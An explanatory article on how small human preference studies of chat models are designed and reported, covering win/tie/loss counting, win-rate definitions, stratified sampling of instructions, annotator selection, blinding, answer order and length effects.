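# Small human preference studies of chat models: win, tie and loss judgements decided by majority vote

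## What a small preference study is and how a typical one runs

A small human preference study is an experiment in which a few people read two chat models' answers to the same requests and mark which answer to each request is better. A chat model is a language model trained to answer requests written in ordinary language. Researchers tend to run such a study when they introduce a new model or training method, and they report how many times the new model won, tied and lost. A study needs perhaps three readers, some tens or hundreds of requests and a few hours of each reader's time. This small scale makes such studies popular, but it also makes it easy to read too much into their results.

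### Why people compare answers in pairs

Some requests have answers that can be checked, such as a sum or a program that comes with tests. A request for a tactful letter to a landlord has no single correct answer, because many different letters could be good. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the word sequences that an answer shares with a reference text, which is little help with such a request. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) considered these measures insufficient for telling whether an answer meets a person's intent. They called human evaluation the most accurate measure, though often costly and slow.

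People have to read the answers and judge them. Comparing two answers is easier than grading each one alone, because the reader only has to decide which is better. If readers graded from 1 to 10, two who thought equally well of an answer might give it a 7 and a 5, so the researchers would first have to get everyone to use the scale in the same way.

A comparison does not show whether either answer is good. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) gives an example involving Tülu, a family of chat models from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. In pairwise comparisons by GPT-4, a Tülu model with 7 billion parameters scored higher than a model with 65 billion parameters that had been trained only on human-written data. When human raters looked at single answers and marked each as acceptable or not, the larger model did better.

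An *instruction* (many papers write *prompt*) is the request that both models receive. Researchers sample instructions, so a study with 108 instructions has a sample size of 108, however many people read the answers. An *annotator* is a person who reads both answers and judges which is better, if either. A *judgement* is one annotator's choice for one pair of answers. A *verdict* is the single result for an instruction after the researchers combine the annotators' judgements. Each judgement or verdict is a *win* if the answer from the model under study is better, a *loss* if the other model's answer is better, or a *tie* if neither is.

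### One study from start to finish

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Reflection-Tuning*, proposed a way to improve the examples chat models learn from. A strong "teacher" model such as ChatGPT rewrites the example requests and their answers. The "student" model, the one being trained, then keeps or rejects each rewrite according to scores computed from its own predictions. Li and colleagues applied this method to 70,000 examples from the training data of WizardLM, a 2023 chat model, and ended with 46,325 revised examples. The human study tested whether a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the revised examples gives better answers than the original WizardLM model of the same size.

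The instructions came from a test set of 218 that WizardLM's makers had put together. According to *WizardLM* (2023), these are real requests from open-source projects, platforms and forums, covering 29 skills such as coding, mathematics and writing. Li and colleagues left out categories with fewer than four instructions and drew four at random from each of the remaining 27, which gives 108. Each of these categories therefore counts for 1/27 of the result, however many instructions it had in the test set.

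Three participants then compared the two models' answers. They had to use the same criteria that Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 as an automatic judge, whose prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. Each participant chose win, tie or loss for each pair, and a majority vote decided the verdict. The 108 verdicts were 57 wins for the new model, 23 ties and 28 losses, based on 324 judgements if all three participants judged every pair. Li and colleagues wrote that these results "further prove the efficacy" of their method.

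The appendix describes all this in four sentences, which omit much of what a reader would need to check the result. Li and colleagues do not report who the three participants were, for example whether they were authors, students or paid strangers. They also do not report whether the participants knew which model had written which answer, or whether the order of the two answers varied, although they do report that the GPT-4 judge saw each pair in both orders. They give no figure for how often the three participants agreed.

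Li and colleagues also give no rule for a *split vote*, where one annotator chooses win, one tie and one loss, so no option has a majority. If they recorded split votes as ties, the 23 ties include both pairs that annotators found equally good and pairs on which they disagreed completely. Because of these gaps, readers have to take a good deal on trust, and "prove" is too strong a word for the result, though none of the gaps shows that it is wrong.

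### How other studies varied the design

Three studies from 2023 used human judgements to compare chat models. Wang, Li and colleagues needed human verdicts to test model judges, which are language models used in place of human annotators. They compared ChatGPT with Vicuna-13B, an open chat model whose 80 test questions many later papers reused. Wang, Ivison and colleagues compared their largest Tülu model with ChatGPT, a small Tülu model and a model trained only on human-written data. The WizardLM paper compared its model with ChatGPT, Vicuna and another open model, Alpaca.

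| Study | Instructions | Annotators | Answer options | Combining rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 108, four from each of 27 categories | 3 participants, not described | win, tie, loss | majority vote |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | 80 Vicuna questions in 9 categories | 3 of the paper's authors | win, tie, loss | majority opinion |
| Wang, Ivison and colleagues | 332: 252 from the Self-Instruct test set and 80 from Vicuna's | 18 researchers and students | either answer "clearly" or "slightly" better, or a tie | no vote described; two annotators per pair on a subset of 119 examples, to measure agreement |
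| *WizardLM* | 218 from its own test set, and Vicuna's questions as well | 10 "well-educated" annotators | a rank for each of four answers, equal ranks allowed | wins, ties and losses counted from the ranks for each pair of models |

Only the first two rows show the basic design. The Tülu study covered more instructions and used a second annotator only on those where the researchers wanted to check agreement. The WizardLM study got more comparisons from each reading by having annotators rank four answers. Each ranking in effect compares six pairs, three of which involve WizardLM, but the annotator has to keep four long answers in mind at once. All three of these papers report that the answers appeared in random order, which Li and colleagues do not.

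These studies are small because judging takes a long time. Wang, Li and colleagues report that each example took about three minutes, so each annotator spent about four hours on eighty questions. At the same pace, Li and colleagues' 108 pairs would take each participant nearly five and a half hours, for a single comparison between two models.

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a larger study from the same period, compared a model trained on only 1,000 examples with five others, using 300 instructions. Zhou, Liu and colleagues wrote 230 of the instructions and took the other 70 from Reddit. Each model produced one answer per instruction, and crowd workers marked which of two answers was better, or that neither was significantly better. *LIMA* measured agreement between annotators separately, on 50 shared examples.

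Meta's evaluation in *Llama 2* (2023) was much larger, and few research groups could pay for one that size. Three raters compared the responses to each of about 4,000 instructions on a seven-point scale. The largest Llama 2 chat model won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost the remaining 32.5%.

The small design is still in use and has changed little. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) had three volunteers judge 96 comparisons, balanced over eight conditions, without knowing which system had written which answer. The volunteers could choose a tie, and a majority vote gave the new method 43 wins, 22 ties and 31 losses. The human study is a side check, and the paper's main results come from a model judge, which compared 499 pairs of answers in the single-turn test alone.

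Some recent studies recruit more annotators. *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) recruited 428 through the paid-survey platform Prolific, but three annotators still judged each pair and a majority vote decided the result. Other studies report their methods and results in more detail. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026), whose human study used 100 dialogues and five annotators, states that 2:2:1 votes count as ties and reports a measure of agreement and an interval around each result. About half a page is therefore enough for a small study to answer most of the questions that Li and colleagues leave open.

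### Three ways to sum up the counts

Readers want a single number instead of separate win, tie and loss figures, and there are several ways to calculate one. The three most important differ only in how they treat ties. A *decisive verdict* is a win or a loss, and Li and colleagues had 85 of them.

| Summary | Formula | Result for 57 wins, 23 ties, 28 losses | Value if the models are level |
|---|---|---|---|
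| Net win rate | (wins − losses) ÷ all verdicts | 29 ÷ 108 = +26.9 points | 0 |
| Half-tie win rate | (wins + half the ties) ÷ all verdicts | 68.5 ÷ 108 = 63.4% | 50% |
| Share of decisive verdicts won | wins ÷ (wins + losses) | 57 ÷ 85 = 67.1% | 50% |

The net win rate and the half-tie win rate carry the same information. Adding 1 to the net win rate, written as a fraction, and halving the sum gives the half-tie win rate, here (1 + 0.269) ÷ 2 = 0.634. The share of decisive verdicts, by contrast, leaves out ties, so it would be 67.1% with either 23 ties or 2,300. The *preference margin* is the distance of this share from 50%, here 17.1 points.

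Published studies use all three. *WizardLM* compares WizardLM with ChatGPT by net win rate, with 28.0% wins and 40.8% losses putting WizardLM 12.8 points behind. Shen and colleagues counted each tie as half a win and reported 56.3%. *ActReview* (2026) also gave ties half credit, using 200 instances and two annotators, but averaged the two judgements instead of taking a vote. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) leaves ties out of the win rate and reports the tie rate separately. Reporting the tie rate is good practice because a win rate that leaves out ties can otherwise make a rare difference look common.

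In the tables for their GPT-4 judge, Li and colleagues used their own variant, the net win rate plus 1. It runs from 0 to 2, with 1 meaning the models are level, and is exactly twice the half-tie win rate. When GPT-4 compared the same two models on all 218 instructions, it gave 150 wins, 40 ties and 28 losses, which they reported as a "win rate" of 1.560. The wins outnumber the losses by more than five to one, but a reader could take 1.560 to mean 56% more wins than losses. On the same scale, the human result would be 1.269.

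The term "win rate" is ambiguous. For 57 wins, 23 ties and 28 losses, it could mean 52.8% (wins over all verdicts, which is how Llama 2's 36% is counted), 63.4% (each tie counted as half a win), 67.1% (ties left out) or 1.269 (wins minus losses, divided by all verdicts, plus one). Zhou and colleagues counted every tie in LIMA's favour when they reported that its answers were equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Counted that way, Li and colleagues' model would score 74.1%, and the model it beat would score 47.2%. Readers can recalculate the rate if a paper gives all three raw counts. If it gives only a percentage and doesn't say how it treated ties, its result cannot be compared with those of other papers.

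### Two questions to ask of any result

A preference count describes the particular instructions and people sampled, and a different sample can reverse the result. WizardLM lost to ChatGPT by 12.8 points over its whole test set, but won 42.9% to 35.0% on the hardest instructions, those with a difficulty score of 8 or more out of 10.

A large set of prompts can still be unrepresentative. Meta's 4,000 prompts included no coding or reasoning requests, and *Llama 2* warns that other prompts or other instructions to the raters could give different results. The prompts in Li and colleagues' study represent 27 categories of one test set equally. That is a definite population, though not obviously the same as the prompts that users write for a chat model. The study reports nothing about its raters except that there were three.

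The result could have come out differently by chance. Li and colleagues could have drawn four other instructions from each category, and three other people could have judged the answers. The models could also have answered the same instructions differently, since chat models usually generate text partly at random. Wang, Ivison and colleagues looked at how often their own expert annotators disagreed and concluded that some earlier studies with few examples might not be reliable enough.

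The raw counts give a rough idea of how easily chance could produce a lead. If each decisive verdict were a fair coin toss, a lead of 57 to 28 or larger, in either direction, would occur in about two of every thousand studies. Shen and colleagues' study had nearly as many instructions and the same number of annotators, but its lead was 43 to 31, and coin tosses would produce one at least that large in about one study in five.

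## Choosing the instructions: sources, strata and weights

The source of the instructions can change a result, just as their difficulty did for WizardLM. In *Koala*, Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) compared their chat model of the same name with Alpaca on two sets of 180 instructions, using about 100 crowd workers. The two models did about equally well on instructions like those in Alpaca's training data. On real queries posted online, the workers preferred Koala in nearly half the cases and rated it better or equal in 70%. Geng and colleagues point out that these queries resembled Koala's training data, so neither set was neutral. A researcher therefore has to decide which requests the result should describe before deciding how many to use.

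### The public test sets

Many small studies take their instructions from five public sets, each released with a chat model or a training method. Koala, WizardLM and LIMA supplied one each. Another comes from *Self-Instruct* (2022), a paper on training models with examples they generate themselves. The smallest comes from *Vicuna*, in which the research group LMSYS announced the model of that name.

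| Test set | Size | Origin of the instructions | What it probably over-represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 80 | GPT-4 wrote them, ten in each of eight categories | Easy requests, and exercises such as Fermi problems (rough estimates from little information) |
| Koala | 180 | Real queries that users posted online | Conversational requests in English, with no coding |
| WizardLM | 218 | Real requests from open-source projects and forums (29 skills) | Technical skills and hard requests |
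| Self-Instruct | 252 | Some of the paper's authors wrote them after listing areas such as email, social media and programming | Office and software tasks that occurred to researchers |
| LIMA | 300 | Authors wrote 230 from their own and their friends' interests, and picked 70 popular questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit | Researchers' interests, and sensitive requests (30 of the 300) |

The last column is inferred from how each set was assembled, because none of these papers compares its set with a measured sample of everyday use.

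Geng and colleagues removed coding and non-English requests from the Koala test set because their crowd workers could not reliably check the answers. That was sensible, but it means a win on this set is not evidence of coding ability.

Test sets also go out of date. LMSYS wrote the Vicuna questions because good chatbots already answered the Self-Instruct questions so well that people could hardly tell the answers apart. Within weeks, *WizardLM* described the Vicuna questions as mostly easy too. Today's models are far stronger, and easy requests tend to produce ties.

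The sets also overlap with AlpacaEval, a popular larger set of 805 instructions. It includes 252 instructions from Self-Instruct, 80 from Vicuna and 156 from Koala, or 61% of the total, according to *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024). A paper that reports wins on AlpacaEval and on these three sets is largely reporting results on the same instructions twice.

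The old sets are still in use. *RICo* (2025), a paper on selecting training data, used all five with GPT-4 as the judge. Other recent papers, such as *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) and *SP^2DPO* (2026), use model judges on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts from Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. MT-Bench also draws on this site. *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) describes how LMSYS identified eight categories of user prompt and wrote ten multi-turn questions for each.

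Human studies in newer papers often sample from a benchmark the paper introduces. *ActReview* used 200 items from its own benchmark of peer-review tasks, and *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* used 60 of its own 500 scenarios. This suits a narrow claim about peer review or stated values. But the people who designed the method also chose the test, so a reader should check how they chose it.

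### Three ways to draw the sample

In simple random sampling, the researcher numbers every instruction in the pool and uses a random number generator to pick the sample, so each instruction has the same chance of being chosen. The plain average of the verdicts therefore estimates the average over the pool. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* sampled this way and reported the generator's seed, 123, which lets others repeat the draw. However, a small sample can include few or no requests of a rare kind. If coding makes up 10% of a large pool, about 8% of samples of 40 will contain one coding instruction or none.

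Proportional stratified sampling prevents this. The researcher sorts the pool into *strata*, groups of instructions of one kind, and draws at random from each stratum in proportion to its share of the pool. If the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, a sample of 120 has 72, 36 and 12 instructions. The researcher can still use the plain average because the sample has the same make-up as the pool.

Equal-per-stratum sampling takes the same number of items from every stratum, regardless of its size. Li and colleagues took four instructions from each of 27 categories. *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model* (2025) took an equal number of pairs from each dataset. This method gives small strata enough instructions to be worth examining, but an unweighted average then gives rare kinds of request the same weight as common ones.

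Sorting the instructions by type is fairly easy. Mirza, Weber and Küch (2025), in *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy*, had two people sort MT-Bench's 80 questions into seven task types. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.86 out of a maximum of 1. GPT-4o chose the same type as the human labels for 88% of the questions. Researchers should finish the sorting before anyone sees a verdict, because otherwise they can draw the boundaries to suit the result.

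### Weighting the strata

Each stratum needs a weight W, its share of the requests that the result should describe. The weights add up to 1. Score a win as +1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, so that the mean score m in a stratum is its net win rate. With n instructions in a stratum and a variance of s² among their scores, the stratified estimate and its variance are:

estimate = W₁m₁ + W₂m₂ + W₃m₃ + …

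variance = W₁²s₁²/n₁ + W₂²s₂²/n₂ + W₃²s₃²/n₃ + …

The variance formula assumes that the pool is much larger than the sample. For a small pool of known size, *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) replaces 1/n with 1/n − 1/N, where N is the number of instructions in the stratum, so the variance falls to zero when the sample includes the whole pool. This correction is right for claims about the pool but not for claims about users' requests in general, because the pool is only a sample of those requests.

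The following numbers are invented. A researcher draws 40 instructions from each of three strata:

| Stratum | Share of use | Wins | Ties | Losses | Net win rate | Variance s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60% | 18 | 8 | 14 | +10 points | 0.79 |
| Writing | 30% | 14 | 12 | 14 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Coding | 10% | 26 | 8 | 6 | +50 points | 0.55 |

Adding up the columns gives 58 wins and 34 losses in 120, a net win rate of +20 points. The weighted estimate is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 50 = +11 points. Weighting nearly halves the lead without changing any verdict. The +20 is correct for someone who spends a third of their time on each kind of request, but few readers of the paper would interpret it that way. The variance is the share of decisive verdicts minus the square of the net win rate, so for chat it is 0.80 − 0.10² = 0.79.

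Good weights are hard to find because sources of usage data differ. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) analysed Australian conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. Practical guidance made up 14.7% of them, compared with 28.8% in OpenAI's global figures. Part of the gap may come from Australia and part from WildChat, but weights taken from the two sources would give different results.

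Generic categories can also hide common local uses, such as translation and religious questions. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found this problem when it used OpenAI's 24-category scheme to sort conversations.

Publishing the counts for each stratum is therefore useful, because readers can then apply their own weights. If coding made up 20% of use and chat 50%, the invented counts would give +15 points.

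### How much precision stratifying adds

People often recommend stratifying because it reduces chance error. With topics as strata, the reduction is usually small. In the invented population, a verdict on an instruction drawn at random has a variance of 0.758. This splits into the variance within strata, which averages 0.739, and the variance between the strata's means:

0.6 × (0.10 − 0.11)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.11)² + 0.1 × (0.50 − 0.11)² = 0.019

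Proportional stratifying removes only the part between strata, about 2.5% of the total. The strata here differ by up to 50 points, which is a lot, and it still hardly matters, because verdicts vary so much within each stratum. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, barely moves:

| Design, 120 instructions in all | Chat, writing, coding | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
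| Simple random | about 72, 36, 12 | 7.9 points |
| Proportional | 72, 36, 12 | 7.8 points |
| Equal, then weighted | 40, 40, 40 | 9.4 points |

Equal sampling makes the overall estimate less precise, because a third of the work goes to a stratum that has only a tenth of the weight. A proportional sample of 84 would be as precise as this sample of 120. Topic strata still ensure that no kind of request is missing, and they give readers a breakdown they can follow.

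Strata that predict the verdict work better. Liu and colleagues had model judges score every pair of answers in three public datasets of human preferences, and grouped the pairs by score. With human labels revealed for a quarter of the pairs, sampling by group cut the squared error of the estimate by 7% to 38% compared with sampling that ignored the scores. They recommend proportional sampling within the score groups, followed by the weighted human average.

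This could help a small study, but both models must first answer every instruction in the pool, and a model judge must score all the pairs. Using too many groups also leaves few labels in each. With 100 labels on one dataset, Liu and colleagues divided each of four task types into ten score groups, and 30 of the resulting 40 strata had only two labels. Five groups per task type gave a smaller error.

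A classical refinement, Neyman allocation, takes more instructions from strata where verdicts vary more. In the invented example, it would change the sample from 72, 36 and 12 to about 75, 35 and 10, and cut the variance by another 0.3%. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) also found only small gains over proportional allocation. The refinement can increase the error, because the true variances are unknown beforehand. Liu and colleagues guessed them from the model judges' confidence, and the change in squared error on preference data ranged from a 7% reduction to a 4% increase.

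### Whether to search for the instructions that matter

A researcher who can collect only a few judgements may want to use them on the types of prompt where the models differ most. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) works out when this can help. It ignores ties, gives each type of prompt a weight w and a preference margin δ, and divides B judgements among all the types. If a type receives N judgements, the evidence from it against the two models being equally preferred grows roughly as N × δ².

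The researcher does not know in advance which types of instruction the models differ on. Lee therefore considers the worst case, where the whole difference lies in the type with the lowest ratio of judgements to weight, N/w. This lowest ratio cannot exceed B, because the weights add up to 1 and the judgements to B. It equals B only when every type gets judgements in proportion to its weight. Proportional allocation is therefore *minimax-optimal*, meaning that, up to a constant factor, no other allocation has a better worst case. In the invented example, with one judgement per instruction, proportional sampling gives every stratum a ratio of 120, while taking 40 instructions from each stratum gives chat a ratio of 40/0.6 = 67.

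Lee's two-stage screening searches for the prompt types where the models differ most. It gives every type a few judgements, keeps the 10% to 30% of types with the largest margins, and assigns the remaining judgements to those. In Lee's simulations, it beat proportional allocation when a few types accounted for most of the difference, and lost to it when the difference was even across types. If every type has the same margin, a judgement is worth the same on any of them, so searching wastes judgements.

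Lee also replayed the two methods on real votes. On Chatbot Arena, with prompts grouped into broad types such as languages, screening did not help on average. On MT-Bench, it raised average *power*, the probability that a study detects a difference that exists, from 0.067 to 0.081 across 15 pairs of models. Power did not improve for most pairs, and both averages are too low for either design to be much use.

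Screening also requires many judgements for a small study. Lee advises collecting at least ten times the logarithm of the number of types in judgements for each type. For Li and colleagues' 27 categories, that is about 33 judgements each, or 890 in all, before the main study starts, compared with 324 in their whole study.

Lee also argues that curating a test set removes noise and makes differences easier to detect. For the same pairs of models, results varied more from prompt to prompt on Chatbot Arena (median variance 0.102) than on MT-Bench (0.066). The median ratio of the two variances within pairs was about 1.5 to 1.

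The comparison probably overstates the effect. On Chatbot Arena, almost every prompt has a single vote for a given pair of models, so disagreement between people is counted as variance between prompts. MT-Bench has several votes per question, which average out some of that disagreement. Lee also writes that MT-Bench produces larger preference margins, but the reported medians are 28.5 points for MT-Bench and 32.1 for Chatbot Arena. These medians cover different pairs of models, so they don't show which benchmark produces larger margins.

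### Choosing instructions because the answers differ

Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, looked for a way to avoid paying people to record ties. Both models first answer every prompt. A formula then compares the probabilities that each model gave to the words of its own answer, and annotators start with the pairs that differ most. The top fifth of the ranking had 54% fewer ties than a random selection when the comparison was between two sizes of Flan-T5, and 22% fewer when it was between two sizes of Dolly. When Flan-T5 was compared with Dolly, one of the two formulas tested reduced ties by about 10% and the other slightly increased them.

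The saving is real when the models are closely related, but stopping early changes the quantity that the study estimates. A random sample estimates how often people would prefer one model over all the requests in the pool. The top of the ranking estimates how often they would prefer it when the two answers are unusually different. These can point in opposite directions, as in this invented example with 200 instructions:

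| Instructions | Wins | Ties | Losses | Net win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 with the most different answers | 12 | 4 | 24 | −30 points |
| Other 160 | 60 | 60 | 40 | +12.5 points |
| All 200 | 72 | 64 | 64 | +4 points |

The new model is slightly better on most requests and much worse on a few. A researcher who stopped after the top 40 would report that it clearly lost. Leaving out ties would not correct this, since the new model wins 33% of decisive verdicts in the top 40 and 53% overall.

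Boubdir and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking under-represents prompts on which models behave alike. They say it should set the order of annotation but not decide which prompts to exclude. With a fixed budget, though, any prompts left when the budget runs out are excluded. It would be better to use the ranking to divide the prompts into strata. Sampling at random from both groups and weighting them 0.2 and 0.8 would recover the +4 on average.

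Arena-Hard raises the same issue because it selects prompts that separate strong models. These prompts are useful for ranking models, but a 60% win rate on them doesn't mean that users would prefer the model 60% of the time.

### Reading the strata separately

An overall result can hide a large difference between strata. Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, compared guided rewriting of harmful text, in which a model changed only marked phrases, with unguided rewriting, in which it could change the whole sentence. Thirty-one annotators judged all 60 pairs, and each verdict was the option with the most votes. Half the texts belonged to a "strong" stratum and half to a "mild" one.

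| Stratum | Unguided better | No clear winner | Guided better | Net win rate of unguided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 13 | 3 | 14 | −3 points |
| Mild | 26 | 3 | 1 | +83 points |
| All 60 | 39 | 6 | 15 | +40 points |

The overall figure is not representative of either stratum, and it depends on the decision to use 30 texts of each kind. The weighted result would be +14 points if strong texts made up 80% of the material that needs rewriting, and +66 if mild texts made up 80%.

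The difference between the strata is unlikely to be due to chance. Park used Fisher's exact test and found that a split at least this uneven would arise in about one in 7,700 studies if the stratum made no difference. It is less clear what the difference means. Park wrote half of the texts and personally assigned them to strata. The other half came from a public dataset, where texts labelled "hate speech" were counted as strong and those labelled "offensive" as mild. Nobody independently checked these assignments, and Park warns against treating them as a general scale of severity.

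Few studies will find a gap of 87 points. With a variance of 0.76 per verdict, as in the invented example, the net win rate has a 95% margin of error of about ±31 points for a stratum of 30 and about ±54 points for a stratum of 10. Two strata of 30 must differ by about 44 points before the difference can be distinguished from chance, and by more if the researcher chose the pair with the largest gap after seeing the results.

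Li and colleagues' categories, with four instructions each, are far too small to support claims about individual categories. If their model's true chance of winning were 52.8% in every category, matching its overall share of wins, it would still win all four verdicts in about two of the 27 categories and none in about one. A researcher who wants to make a claim about coding should choose that stratum in advance and give it enough instructions to support the claim on its own.

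## Choosing annotators and setting up the comparison

Different readers can judge the same pairs of answers differently. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) used GPT-4 to write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 Vicuna questions. Some versions were correct, some contained deliberate factual errors and some imitated a learner's English. Each kind came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. The judges were 377 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and 20 experts, defined as people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country.

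Wu and Aji turned the judgements into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If one rating is D points above another, the expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400)). This is a half-tie win rate. Their ratings convert as follows:

| First answer against second answer | Crowd workers prefer the first | Experts prefer the first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct against about three major factual errors, both long | 59% | 83% |
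| Correct against bad grammar, both long | 61% | 58% |
| Correct and short against about three major factual errors and long | 42% | 69% |
| Correct and long against correct and short | 67% | 68% |

The crowd workers penalised major factual errors about as much as bad grammar, and they preferred a long false answer to a short correct one. The experts' figures are rough because they come from only 200 comparisons, but the difference on factual errors is large.

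### Who can judge

| Annotators | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's authors | Cost nothing extra and know the task | Want one model to win, and may recognise its style |
| Colleagues and students | Cheap, and can follow technical answers | May know about the project, and differ from most users |
| Crowd workers | Quick to recruit, with no stake in the result | Often miss factual errors, and some let a chatbot do the work |
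| Domain experts | Can check specialised answers | Slow and expensive |
| Intended users | Hold the preferences that matter for the product | Hard to reach, and may not be able to check facts |

*Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of a study with authors as judges. Their method, QDIT, picks training examples that are both varied and of high quality. Some of the authors compared the trained model's answers with a reference model's, shown in random order "to keep the study blind". They do not report how many authors took part or how many pairs they judged. Random order hides a model's identity only if its style doesn't give it away, and people who have spent months reading its output are the most likely to recognise it.

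Authors sometimes judge the answers themselves because the material is specialised. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features of answers, such as padding and jargon. Crowd workers judged four of them, but the authors judged the fifth, vagueness, because many of the questions were about research on language processing. They had built these pairs themselves and considered a preference for vague answers a clear flaw, so they knew which answer ought to lose. Colleagues from another group would have had the same knowledge of the field without expecting a particular answer to lose.

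Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend sampling from the people who will use the system. To choose between two filters for a workplace assistant, they recruited 86 people through Prolific whose education, country and command of English resembled those of the assistant's users. This is good advice for claims about what users prefer, but expertise matters more when the claim is that one model is more accurate.

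### Hiding the models and varying the order

Annotators should not see the models' names, because a label alone can change a judgement. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people comparing literary passages chose the AI text 47.8% of the time when it was correctly labelled and 61.5% of the time when it was labelled as human-written. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) also found a preference for text labelled as human-written, even when the label was false. Neither study measured the effect of naming two chat models, but a shift half as large as the first study's would matter in most small studies.

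Removing model names may not be enough to hide which model produced a response. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations compared work by AI models with work by human experts. The researchers removed model names from the files but did not change the style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

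Before the study, a researcher can search the answers for places where a model refers to itself. Afterwards, the researcher can ask annotators to guess which model wrote each answer. If they are right for 65 pairs out of 100, the blinding has probably failed. The check isn't perfect, because an annotator who expects the new model to be better will also guess right whenever its answer is better.

Evidence on how answer order affects people's judgements is limited. Wu and Aji had every pair judged in both orders, and their experts tended to prefer the second answer. The paper contradicts itself about the crowd workers. Its introduction describes them as almost unbiased, but its analysis reports a notable preference for the first answer.

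Randomising the order costs almost nothing, so there is little reason to wait for better evidence. Each annotator should see the new model on the left about half the time. An order effect then largely cancels out of the total, and it becomes visible when the researcher splits the judgements by side, as in this invented example:

| New model's position | Wins | Ties | Losses | Net win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
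| Left | 32 | 10 | 18 | +23.3 points |
| Right | 24 | 10 | 26 | −3.3 points |
| Both | 56 | 20 | 44 | +10 points |

The average of the two net win rates, +10 points, estimates the new model's lead. Half the difference between them, 13.3 points, estimates the advantage of being on the left. A study that always put the new model on the left would have reported a lead of about 23 points. With so few judgements, the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of about ±32 points, so a small study can rarely prove that an order effect exists.

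The researcher should randomise the order of the two answers for each judgement, not once for each pair, because majority voting amplifies a bias that annotators share. Suppose two answers are equally good, but each annotator picks the left one 60% of the time. If three annotators all see the same order, the left answer wins the majority vote 65% of the time.

### Settings, format and length

*Decoding settings* control how a model turns its predictions into text, including how randomly it chooses words and when its answer must stop. If these settings or the background instructions differ between models, the study may be comparing set-ups instead of models. Patwardhan and colleagues found that a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work and formatting raised its win rate by 5 points.

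Identical settings are not always fair, because developers tune the recommended settings to each model. Researchers can defend using either identical or recommended settings if they choose before seeing any judgements and report the choice. A length limit that is too low is easy to spot because it cuts answers off mid-sentence, usually the wordier model's. A single answer can be unusually good or bad, so Patwardhan and colleagues took three from each model for every task.

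Both answers should also appear in the same format. If the page displays one model's headings and bullet points properly but shows the other's as raw symbols, annotators may be judging the display rather than the answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers with and without such formatting, and chose the formatted one in 57% of their 60 judgements. That is too few judgements to show a preference.

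The evidence that people prefer lists is stronger. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples of preference data. When only one of the two answers was a list, people had chosen the list 65.5% of the time. The lists might have been better in other ways, but people also favoured them in controlled pairs, where a model had rewritten the same answer with more structure.

People seem to like the extra content that longer answers usually contain, but to dislike padding when they can compare it directly with a concise version. Wu and Aji's judges preferred the longer of two correct answers about two times in three. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a study of model judges in several languages, reports that people judging relevance in Hindi preferred the longer answer 85.6% of the time. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues had a model pad answers without adding substance, the padded version won only 33.7% of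 decisive verdicts. Versions with added jargon won 20.9%.

Length and quality are hard to separate outside such controlled pairs. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers judge legal work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers chose the output with the higher intended quality in 66.9% of comparisons, but the better outputs tended to be longer. In 300 further comparisons, the researchers regenerated the worse output to reverse which of the two was longer. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance, or 11 of the 16.9 percentage points. The estimate assumes that being longer helps the better output as much as being shorter hurts it. Yang and colleagues note that thorough legal work may need more words.

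Cutting all answers to the same length would be wrong because it could remove a real difference between the models. The researcher can instead report the results separately for pairs where the new model's answer was longer and pairs where it was shorter, so that readers can see whether the new model wins only when its answer is longer.

### Writing the question

A study can ask annotators which answer is better overall, or ask them separately about qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. An overall question gives a single result, but they may give little weight to errors that are hard to spot. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers rate answers from 1 to 5 and another group mark specific errors. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

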